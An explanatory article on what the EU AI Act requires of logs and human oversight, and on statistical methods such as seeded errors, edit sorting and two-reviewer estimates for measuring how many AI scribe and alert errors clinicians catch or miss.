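The AI Act's main rules on logs and human oversight do not require anyone to record an override. They apply only to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect that class to include many diagnostic, decision-support and triage tools in hospitals. An AI scribe that only drafts notes may well fall outside it.

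The closest source on this subject is the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, which requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the person overseeing them can "disregard, override or reverse" an output. Suppliers must also enable that person to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The article does not require anyone to record that they overrode the system.

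The Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. The logged events must help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must identify the people who checked a match, but need not record whether they accepted or rejected it.

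Under the Commission's *Article 26*, organizations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep any automatically generated logs they control for at least six months, and activeMind.legal's copy of *Article 19* has the same minimum for suppliers. Six months may be too short, since the invented citations in the Tobosaru case were in the court papers for eight months before anyone looked them up.

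*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues for a broader reading of Article 12, under which logging inputs, outputs and model versions is not enough when people and AI systems work together. It proposes that logs also cover the points where a person checked the output, the repairs they made and who owned the final decision. This reading has some merit, because a run of overrides can be good evidence of a risk, and identifying risks is one of the purposes the article gives for logging. But the article concerns what the AI system itself can record. A doctor may retype a dose in the hospital's patient record, which is separate software, so a supplier could plausibly argue that its log can stop at the output. The Act also has no explicit rule like California's, which requires police to keep the AI-written first draft of a report.

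Even these limited duties have not started. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028. The guide for hospitals by Dennstädt and colleagues came out a month before the change and still gives August 2026. The amendment, also known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, did not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26.

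Systems already on the market when the Act's logging rules start to apply to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if the design has not changed. A private clinic could therefore keep using a diagnostic tool it bought in 2026 without the logging rules ever applying, provided the tool is never substantially redesigned.

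## Finding real AI errors in override and correction logs

A hospital that stores every AI draft next to the signed note soon has more changes than anyone can read, and even a change to a drug dose may not mean the AI made an error. Suppose an AI scribe's draft gives a patient's dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra as 500 mg twice a day, and the signed note gives it as 750 mg. The log entry would look the same whether the doctor said 750 mg during the visit and the scribe got it wrong, or the scribe was right and the doctor raised the dose after a test result arrived an hour later.

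An edit to a medication has at least five possible explanations, and each needs different evidence:

| Explanation | Example | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The doctor said 750 mg and the draft reads 500 mg | The recording or transcript |
| Added detail | The draft names the drug and the doctor adds the dose from the patient's chart | Whether anyone mentioned the dose during the visit |
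| Preference | "Lexapro" becomes "escitalopram", the generic name of the same antidepressant | A list of drug names |
| Changed circumstances | The doctor raises the dose after a late test result | The times of the draft, the result and the edit |
| Habit | The doctor deletes the medication paragraph from every note | The same doctor's other notes |

Missing details can be errors too. A dose missing from the draft is the AI scribe's error if the doctor said it aloud, but not if it was only in a chart that the scribe could not read.

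### What clinicians at Irvine changed

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the signed versions of 200 notes from the University of California, Irvine. The notes came from 73 clinicians in 33 specialties, who used two commercial AI scribes between September 2024 and August 2025. Software found 1,804 insertions, deletions and replacements, which the researchers grouped into 713 edits, each covering the smallest run of sentences that contained the change. Eight coders then labeled the edits using a set of 11 codes. An edit could receive more than one code, and the average was nearly two.

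| What the edit touched | Share of the 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social context | 17.8% |
| Names and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday versus medical wording | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
| Politeness and empathy | 3.1% |

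The codes record only the subject of an edit, so the 27.3% of edits coded as medication did not necessarily fix medication errors. The medication code covers a change from "Keppra one pump", which made no sense, to "Keppra 500 mg". It also covers a doctor adding how often to take a drug that the draft named correctly. Guo and colleagues found that most medication edits added or corrected details such as dose and frequency, but they did not count additions and corrections separately. They had no recordings of the visits and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were right. These percentages are therefore not error rates. They also can't show how often clinicians edit drafts, because the sample included only notes with edits.

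The low figures for style in the bottom rows of the table probably also understate how much of their editing clinicians spent on presentation. Guo and colleagues describe reorganizing and shortening the draft as one of five common patterns, but none of the 11 codes covers it.

The coders didn't always agree on what an edit touched. A statistic called Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond chance:

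$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of edits on which two coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each applied the code at random at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over all pairs of coders and all codes, kappa was 0.568, which Guo and colleagues call moderate. If the medication code had that value, two coders would agree on about 83% of edits, but of the edits that one coder marked as mentioning a medication, the other would mark only about 69%. The team settled disagreements by discussion, but deciding whether a draft was *wrong* is probably harder than deciding whether an edit mentions a medication.

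### Why they changed it

In companion interviews, 30 Irvine clinicians explained why they edited AI-drafted notes. *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* sorts their reasons into four groups. Twenty-six clinicians wanted the note to read more professionally or be quicker to review, 25 added detail that their specialty needs, and 25 edited for billing or legal reasons. Only 17 mentioned correcting factual errors. These are counts of people, not edits, and most of the 30 used the scribe frequently. Colleagues who had stopped using it might have complained more about accuracy.

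Some of the mistakes they described were serious. One draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another included a chemotherapy order for a different patient, which a nurse had come into the room to discuss.

Edits that add doubt are particularly hard to classify. One clinician complained of saying "possibly this" and finding it in the draft as a definite statement, which is an error because the draft misreports the doctor. Another had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection, which is a preference. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, searched 62,811 sections of Irvine notes for 536 words and phrases that affect how certain a statement sounds. Clinicians changed the balance of such terms in 5,956 sections, making 3,440 less certain and 2,516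 more certain. They were evidently doing more than toning down an overconfident scribe. (The list also includes "or" and "if", so some of these changes probably had nothing to do with doubt.)

Habit is easier to spot, because it shows up across one person's notes. Cho, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*, grouped 207 Irvine clinicians by how they changed the vocabulary of their drafts. A group of 28 cut about eight times as many everyday health terms per section as the 175 moderate editors, while four clinicians changed none of the terms the study tracked. Specialty did not explain the difference. A raw count of edits would therefore reflect clinicians' editing habits more than the AI scribe's performance.

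Other edits point to a fault in the prompt. *Editing with AI* (2025) describes doctors in India who reviewed AI answers to patients' questions and had to change prices from dollars to rupees because nobody had adapted the prompt to India. A price in the wrong currency is still an error, but adding a line to the prompt might fix it. A few doctors admitted they sometimes skipped small corrections like these when an answer seemed "good enough", so a log can omit even errors that people noticed.

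### How irritated comments exposed broken alerts

The best precedent for finding faults in an override log comes from hospital alerts that run on fixed rules, not AI. At Partners HealthCare in Boston, clinicians could type a comment when they overrode an alert. A student researcher reviewing the overrides noticed that some comments sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues then investigated whether the alerts that drew those comments were faulty (*Cranky comments*, 2019).

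Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules set off at least one alert, and 120 of them drew ten or more comments. One reviewer read up to 50 comments for each of the 120 and checked suspicious cases against the patient's chart and the rule's logic. A second reviewer then checked the verdicts. A rule counted as broken if it had fired even once against its own stated logic, and as improvable if its logic ignored something important in the chart. The reviewers found 62 broken rules, 13 improvable ones and 45 with neither problem. The 75 faulty rules made up 27% of the 282 active rules, but the true share could be higher because the reviewers didn't examine rules with fewer than ten comments.

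One alert was supposed to warn about low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (blood cells in the sample had burst) instead of a number. One clinician wrote, "Inappropriate warning as K [potassium] is 4.3". After the repair, the alert fired 474 times a week, down from 977. Another rule, which drew comments including "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and "you are stupid", recommended a beta blocker to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol, because the software filed that drug under a different class.

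Aaron and colleagues also tested three ways of ranking the 120 rules to put the faulty ones first. The first used the share of alerts that drew a comment, and the second used the share of comments containing irritated words or punctuation. The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples which words are typical of each category. For this, a person first had to label ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not.

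| Ranking | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often people commented | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Irritated words and punctuation | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Trained classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

The last column, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. Counting comments did no better than chance. The list of irritated words did nearly as well as the classifier for much less work, but its 16 out of 20 is only modestly above the 12 or 13 that a random order would give. The test also favors methods that use the wording of comments, because the reviewers had found the faults by reading comments. Partners HealthCare dropped the classifier and now emails each day's comments, with the cranky ones highlighted, to the team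 that maintains the alerts.

An AI system is harder to diagnose this way. A broken rule misfires the same way whenever the same conditions arise, so a few comments can be enough to find the fault. A language model may drop a "no" from one note and keep it in the next, and there may be no line of code to fix.

### When people override almost everything

Most medication alerts end in an override. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Reviewers in these studies often agreed with the doctor, judging between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Even for drug interaction warnings alone, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%, so a hospital can't rely on another hospital's figure.

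An override can be appropriate even when the alert was right. Reviewers accepted reasons such as "will monitor as recommended", where the doctor overrode the alert but followed its recommendation. In the trial by Samal and colleagues, 650 of the 742 overrides only postponed the decision.

Many of the alerts are nuisances that follow their rule but don't help the person who gets them. *Leveraging explainable artificial intelligence to optimize clinical decision support* gives the example of a weight-loss reminder during a cardiac resuscitation. People who get many such alerts may stop reading them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift overrode a higher share of them than nurses who received fewer than 10, though the study relied partly on the nurses'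 own reports.

Overriding by reflex ruins the log as a signal. Let $e$ be the share of alerts that are wrong, $c$ the share of wrong alerts that doctors override, and $r$ the share of right alerts that they override. Then

$$\text{share of overrides that catch an error} = \frac{e\,c}{e\,c + (1-e)\,r}$$

Suppose 5% of alerts are wrong and doctors override 95% of those. If they also override 5% of the correct alerts, half of all overrides catch an error. If they override 90% of the correct alerts, only about 5% of overrides catch an error, so reviewing overrides finds errors barely more often than reviewing alerts at random. Correction logs have the same problem when drafts need heavy rewriting, because corrected doses are hard to find among the many changes of wording.

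A new fault is also hard to detect from the override rate when that rate is already high. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that interrupt the user at the Mayo Clinic. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides between January and June 2023. Eight of the eleven had been firing at a stable rate, and users overrode them 95.0% of the time. The other three had started firing much more often, and users overrode them 95.3% of the time. The override rate barely distinguished the two groups, but a plot of the number of alerts over time did.

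Even a sharp rise can have causes other than a software fault. One of the three alerts warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection. It jumped in April 2023, around the time the clinic stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic and no recent change to it. An expert panel had explained the eight stable alerts in a single session, attributing four to regulation, but it couldn't explain this one. Focus groups and interviews with people who used the alert identified other causes. The nurses at the worst-affected site thought that policing isolation was outside their job, many of them were new, and the alert had been designed for infection control administrators. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to the administrators.

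### Sorting a log in five steps

These studies suggest an order of work that should suit most correction and override logs.

1. Filter. Set aside changes of spacing and sentences that moved without changing. For override comments, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, removed blanks, single characters and entries such as "n/a" and "ok". The filter should never set aside a change to a number, a unit, a drug, a name, a side of the body or a word such as "no". Keep the discarded entries, because some of them need checking later.

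2. Cluster. A doctor may fix a dose and shorten a sentence in one go, so split each note's changes into what Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, call atomic edits, the smallest changes that serve a single purpose. Group similar ones, for instance by drug and software version, and count how many different people made them. If thirty doctors put back a missing "no", the scribe probably drops it. If one doctor made all thirty changes, look for a habit first.

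3. Sample. Read every entry in the clusters that could do the most harm, if there is time, and a random sample of the rest. Include some of the entries that the filter removed.

4. Expert review. Have two people who know the work judge each sampled entry separately, with the recording or transcript, the chart and the relevant standard in front of them. Don't tell them which version the AI system wrote, or they may assume that the doctor was right. They can choose among the five explanations or answer "cannot tell". Written criteria seem to help: the reviewers of overridden alerts in the studies that Poly and colleagues collected mostly worked from them and reached kappas of 0.79 to 0.97. A clinic that deletes its recordings after a week has to finish this step within the week.

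5. Feedback. Send each confirmed pattern to whoever can fix it, then watch whether the corrections stop. The digoxin repair halved the number of alerts. A repair to another faulty rule at Partners HealthCare, which had mistaken cyclosporine eye drops for the form of the drug that needs blood tests, produced no significant drop.

Because the sample leans towards dangerous entries, nobody should read an error rate straight off it. In this invented month, reviewers read 100 entries from each of four piles:

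| Pile | Edits in the log | Errors found in 100 | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses, drug names and negatives | 400 | 40 | 160 |
| Other facts | 1,600 | 10 | 160 |
| Wording | 2,000 | 1 | 20 |
| Removed by the filter | 6,000 | 1 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 52 of 400 | 400 |

The reviewers found errors in 13% of the entries they read, but the estimate for the whole log is 4% after weighting each pile by its size. The estimate for the filtered pile is very uncertain, because reviewers found only one error in the 100 entries they read from it, and the pile could contain anywhere from about 2 to about 330. The estimate for the whole log covers only errors that somebody corrected.

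### Language models as sorters

Most hospitals can't read 10,000 edits a month, but a language model can easily sort them. Jeong and colleagues, who work with the scribe maker Abridge, built a sorter of this kind because they wanted to train models on clinicians' edits, and many edits are bad training material. If a clinician adds a test result that the model never had, training on that edit teaches the model to make up test results. When the researchers trained three small models on unsorted edits, the accuracy of one model's summaries fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a five-point scale. Training on sorted edits largely avoided the damage. A hospital that sends its raw log to a supplier for training could therefore make the next version worse.

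The sorter, based on GPT-5.5, receives the draft, the final text and all the information the drafting model had. It splits the changes into atomic edits and labels each by whether it alters medical content, whether the drafting model's information supports it, and whether it reflects a personal preference. The support label is the most useful for finding errors because it separates facts the model got wrong or overlooked from facts it had no access to.

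Jeong and colleagues compared the labels with experts' judgments, using simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. The sorter agreed with the experts on medical content in 18 of 24 cases (75%) and, for drafts by one of the three models, on support in 117 of 150 (78%). On personal preference it agreed in only 13 of 25 (52%), which is close to chance. This is partly because the question itself is hard to judge, since the three experts judging each edit were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

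They also ran the sorter on real notes from 30,000 visits. It flagged 57% of the notes as containing at least one edit not supported by the information the drafting model had. One researcher checked 20 of the flagged notes and confirmed 80%, which gave the paper's estimate of "more than 45%". With only 20 notes checked, the true share of correct flags could plausibly be from 56% to 94%, which puts the estimate between 32% and 54%. They don't report checking any unflagged notes, so the figure could also be too low. An unsupported edit may still be accurate, so the 45%, like the Irvine percentages, is not an error rate.

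A sorter can save a lot of reading even if it isn't accurate enough to count errors by itself. Suppose a hospital runs one on the invented month above, and it correctly classifies 78% of errors and 78% of harmless edits. It would flag 312 of the 400 errors and 2,112 of the 9,600 harmless edits, so only 13% of its flags would be correct. Reviewers would still read only about 2,400 edits instead of 10,000, but they would miss 88 errors.

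Another option is to summarize override comments. Vanderbilt University Medical Center collected 85,886 of them in a year. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 3,919 of these, covering eight alerts, and asked two physicians to do the same. Five experts who didn't know who had written each summary rated both kinds 4.5 out of 5 for accuracy. For completeness, they gave GPT-4 3.4 and the physicians 2.7. Even GPT-4's score suggests that it left things out. Omissions matter little for common complaints, but a single comment about a dangerous fault is easier to lose, so someone should search for those separately.

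To check a sorter, a hospital needs expert-labeled entries that nobody used to tune the sorter. It should measure the share of real errors the sorter finds and the share of its flags that are correct, because overall accuracy can mislead. In a log where 4% of entries are errors, a sorter that never flags anything is 96% accurate. The test set has to include entries the sorter did not flag, and the hospital should repeat the test whenever the sorter or the scribe changes.

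Sorting the edits with a different model from the one that wrote the drafts is also safer, because a model that mixes up two drug names when writing may well make the same mistake when checking. Jeong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to simulate the edits and to sort them, but their main findings largely held when they repeated the sorting with Claude Opus 4.8.

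## Estimating the errors that nobody caught

Even a perfectly sorted log contains only the errors that a reviewer noticed. To estimate how many others got through, an organization needs the *catch rate*, the share of errors that reviewers stop out of all the AI errors that reach them. Without it, nobody can tell whether a drop in catches means that the AI made fewer errors or that reviewers missed more of them.

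### Why fewer catches can mean more harm

Suppose an AI system writes $n$ drafts, a share $e$ of them contains one error each, and reviewers catch a share $c$ of those errors. Then

$$\text{caught} = n\,e\,c \qquad\qquad \text{escaped} = n\,e\,(1-c)$$

With 10,000 drafts, an error rate of 5% and a catch rate of 60%, there are 500 errors. The log records 300 of them and 200 escape. The next year the log records only 150 catches, and two very different explanations fit:

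| | Error rate | Catch rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% | 60% | 300 | 200 |
| Second year, if the software improved | 2.5% | 60% | 150 | 100 |
| Second year, if reviewers grew less careful | 5% | 30% | 150 | 350 |

A steady count of catches can also be misleading. If the error rate doubles to 10% while the catch rate halves to 30%, the log still contains 300 catches, but 700 errors escape instead of 200.

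Dividing one formula by the other removes $n$ and $e$:

$$\text{escaped} = \text{caught} \times \frac{1-c}{c}$$

The log records how many errors were caught, so the estimate of how many escaped depends on the catch rate $c$. With 300 catches, a catch rate of 90% implies about 33 escaped errors, and a rate of 30% implies 700. Some types of error are harder to notice than others, so it makes sense to measure $c$ separately for the types that could do the most harm.

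### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to place known errors, called *seeded errors*, among real or simulated cases. If reviewers stop 12 of 20 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%. Repeating the test each year would settle the puzzle above. If reviewers still stop about 60% in the second year, the software has probably improved, and if they stop about 30%, they are missing more.

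Twenty seeded errors are too few for a precise estimate. If 12 of the 20 are stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from 39% to 78%, so alongside the 300 logged catches, anywhere from about 85 to 475 errors could have escaped. With 200 seeded errors and 120 stopped, the range for escaped errors narrows to roughly 150 to 265.

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind on 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, each physician saw 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and could edit the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average the physicians fixed one third of these, and only one physician fixed all four. Each faulty draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, so one unusually well-hidden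 mistake doesn't explain the low average. In a survey, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

Intensive care doctors in London did much better. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 of these doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation on a screen, and then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had written all the recommendations themselves and made two of each doctor's six unsafe.

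The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's headline figure is 92%, but this also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably but not certainly have led to a rejection. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. Someone who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%, so a seeded test should include sound output and report how much of it people reject. A third of the advice in this experiment was unsafe, and about 59% of the stops caught an unsafe recommendation. If only 5% of the advice had been unsafe and the doctors had behaved the same way, about 13% of the stops would have caught one.

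The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the doctors look better at stopping them. The doctors were under no time pressure and knew that nobody had yet tested the tool on live patients. They also chose their own dose before seeing the recommendation, then had to answer a direct question about whether to stop it. A physician working through a queue of drafted replies does neither, so the catch rate in everyday review of AI drafts is probably closer to the Baltimore result than to 83%. Colleagues can also influence the decision. When the "nurse" argued for an unsafe recommendation, two junior doctors who had stopped it changed their minds.

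Planting errors in real work creates a safety problem, since a planted wrong dose that nobody catches could reach a patient. Software would have to remove the planted error before anyone could act on the note. Simulated cases avoid this danger, but people who know they are in a study may read more carefully than usual. They also encounter far more errors than they would at work (four in 18 drafts in the Baltimore test), which may keep them alert.

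### What automation bias does to the catch rate

Reviewers miss some errors because of automation bias. A review, *Augmentation or erosion*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Two hospitals using the same software could therefore make quite different numbers of corrections just because one has more experienced staff.

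How an AI system presents its output can have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw an AI assistant's answer with passages from the textbooks and guidelines it cited, and could change their own. The assistant's errors were real rather than planted. When a doctor had been right and the assistant was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Doctors kept it in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one cited passage supported the assistant's wrong answer, compared with 23 of the 25 where they thought none did. These numbers are small, and the doctors judged the citations themselves, so the experiment can't prove that the citations caused the difference. But if a supplier adds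 references to its drafts, corrections could plausibly fall even if errors don't.

The 64.6% also overstates how often the doctors stopped a wrong answer, because it covers only the 48 decisions in which the doctor was right at first. The published counts imply another 44 in which the doctor and the assistant were both wrong at first, and the doctor did not reach the right answer in any of those. The doctors therefore finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 decisions where the assistant was wrong, or 34%.

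The number of errors people correct also depends on how much work a correction takes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a favorable view of AI. A clinic that moves the edit button behind another menu may therefore log fewer corrections and wrongly conclude that its software has improved.

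People also make some of the same mistakes without AI. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to all of them but displayed its suggestions in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was displayed and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The cases were deliberately difficult, and the difference was not statistically significant. Still, only a comparison with hidden suggestions can show how many misses come from deferring to the AI and how many from the difficulty of the case. Both kinds count as escaped errors, so the distinction doesn't affect their total.

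Many trials report figures that can be mistaken for catch rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. That doesn't imply a catch rate of 93%, because the 560 include assessments where the AI advice was right and there was nothing to catch. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73.3%. These scores are averages over all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three faulty ones, the loss there was about twice the 11.6-point difference.

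Warnings can help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations. The recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. A hospital that adds such a warning should measure its catch rate again, because the old figure no longer applies.

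### Learning from a real malfunction

Sometimes software produces wrong output for months, and the organization can later work out what the right output would have been. It can then check how often staff accepted the wrong output, without planting errors to test them.

This happened at the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, a risk tool gave most reports of possible neglect or abuse a score from 1 to 20, and call workers decided which to investigate. The tool flagged a case for mandatory investigation if it had the highest predicted risk of a child's removal from home. Workers could drop these investigations only with a supervisor's approval. A glitch then fed the tool wrong data. For instance, some database queries returned zero for families that had a record. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated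 the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

When the tool marked a case as mandatory for investigation by mistake, workers overrode it 43% of the time. But they overrode 34% of all mandatory markings, so much of that 43% would probably have happened without the glitch. They did better when the tool had underestimated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers sent nearly 60% for investigation if the score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators later accepted for services more than half of the underestimated cases they looked into, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

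Unlike the simulations, this work had real consequences, and the workers didn't know that anyone would study the errors. But "mistake" here means only that the displayed score differed from the tool's own recalculated score, which may itself have been a poor guide to the danger a child was in. Many of the differences were also small. And the workers had an advantage over many reviewers, since they could open the original records and had learned the job before the tool existed. They apparently corrected individual cases without realizing that the software was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have discovered the glitch if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

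A clinic could use the same approach if a supplier admitted that one version of its AI scribe had dropped the word "no" from some notes. The clinic could compare the drafts, recordings and signed notes to count how many of the missing words doctors had put back. This only works after a fault comes to light, and faults that somebody eventually discovers may be easier to notice than the rest.

### Watching people at work

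Airlines send observers on ordinary flights to see how crews handle errors. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003) explain the premise of these *line operations safety audits*, which is that crews make errors and face threats such as bad weather every day, and that how they manage both is what matters. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, has a manual on running the audits. A trained observer sits in the jump seat, a spare cockpit seat, and records each threat and error and the crew's response. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, notes that this gives a richer collection of errors than accident and incident reports do, because it includes errors that led to neither.

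The observer can help in estimating the catch rate by recording errors that nobody else in the cockpit has noticed. Voluntary near-miss reports can't include these errors, because people can't report what they haven't noticed.

One weakness is that people behave differently when someone is watching. The rules in Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* partly address this. Crews take part voluntarily, the data are anonymous and confidential, nobody is punished for what an observer records, and management and the pilots' association jointly sponsor the audit. FAA's *General Questions* adds that employees may change their behavior at first but soon relax if the observers are their peers. Volunteers may still be more careful than colleagues who decline.

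To adapt this to an AI scribe, an observer could sit in on the visit, or listen to the recording, and mark the errors in the draft before looking at the signed note. At an error rate of 5%, the observer would have to check about 400 drafts to find 20 errors, which means 100 hours of listening if visits last 15 minutes. The resulting catch rate would be no more precise than one from 20 seeded errors, but it would be based on errors the scribe really makes, in the proportions in which it makes them.

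### Comparing two reviewers

If two people check the same drafts separately, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate how many errors they both missed. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) recount in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* that software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

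Let $N$ be the unknown number of errors in the drafts. The first reviewer catches a share $c_1$ and the second a share $c_2$, so they find

$$n_1 = N c_1 \qquad\qquad n_2 = N c_2$$

If finding an error doesn't make the other reviewer any more or less likely to find it, the second reviewer catches the same share $c_2$ of the errors on the first reviewer's list. The number they have in common is then

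$$m = N c_1 c_2$$

Multiplying $n_1$ by $n_2$ and dividing by $m$ cancels both catch rates:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{N c_1 \times N c_2}{N c_1 c_2} = N$$

Suppose the first reviewer finds 30 errors, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The estimated total is $30 \times 24 / 18 = 40$ errors.

| | Second reviewer found it | Second reviewer missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer found it | 18 | 12 | 30 |
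| First reviewer missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Together the two reviewers found 36 different errors, which leaves about 4 that neither found. The first reviewer found 18 of the 24 errors the second found, a catch rate of 75%, and the second found 18 of the 30 the first found, a catch rate of 60%.

With numbers this small, a little luck changes the answer considerably. If the lists had shared 15 errors instead of 18, the estimate would be 48 errors, with 9 missed by both. If they had shared 21, it would be about 34, with roughly 1 missed. Chapman's formula, which adjusts for small counts, gives much the same total for the original figures:

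$$\hat N = \frac{(n_1+1)(n_2+1)}{m+1} - 1 = \frac{31 \times 25}{19} - 1 \approx 39.8$$

The method requires two reviewers to check the same original draft without sharing their findings. In ordinary review, the second reviewer normally sees a draft that the first has already corrected, so their lists have no errors in common and the formula would divide by zero. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers a way to estimate defect and detection rates when nobody has recorded which defects both inspectors found, but recording the overlap is simpler if an organization can still plan for it.

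### Errors that both reviewers overlook

The method fails most seriously when some errors are hard for everyone to find. Suppose the drafts contain 60 errors, of which 40 are visible to a careful reader and 20 are dropped words that leave a normal sentence behind. Both reviewers work from the text alone, so neither can find those 20. Among the visible 40, they again find 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The formula still estimates 40 errors in total and 4 missed by both, but the true number missed by both is 24.

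The same thing happens, less dramatically, whenever some errors are harder than others for both people. Let each error have its own chance of discovery by each reviewer, with averages $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_2$. On average, the number of errors on both lists is now

$$m = N\left(\bar c_1 \bar c_2 + \operatorname{cov}(c_1, c_2)\right)$$

The covariance, $\operatorname{cov}(c_1, c_2)$, is positive when the errors that are hard for one reviewer tend to be hard for the other. Putting this into the formula gives, approximately,

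$$\hat N = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{\operatorname{cov}(c_1, c_2)}{\bar c_1 \bar c_2}}$$

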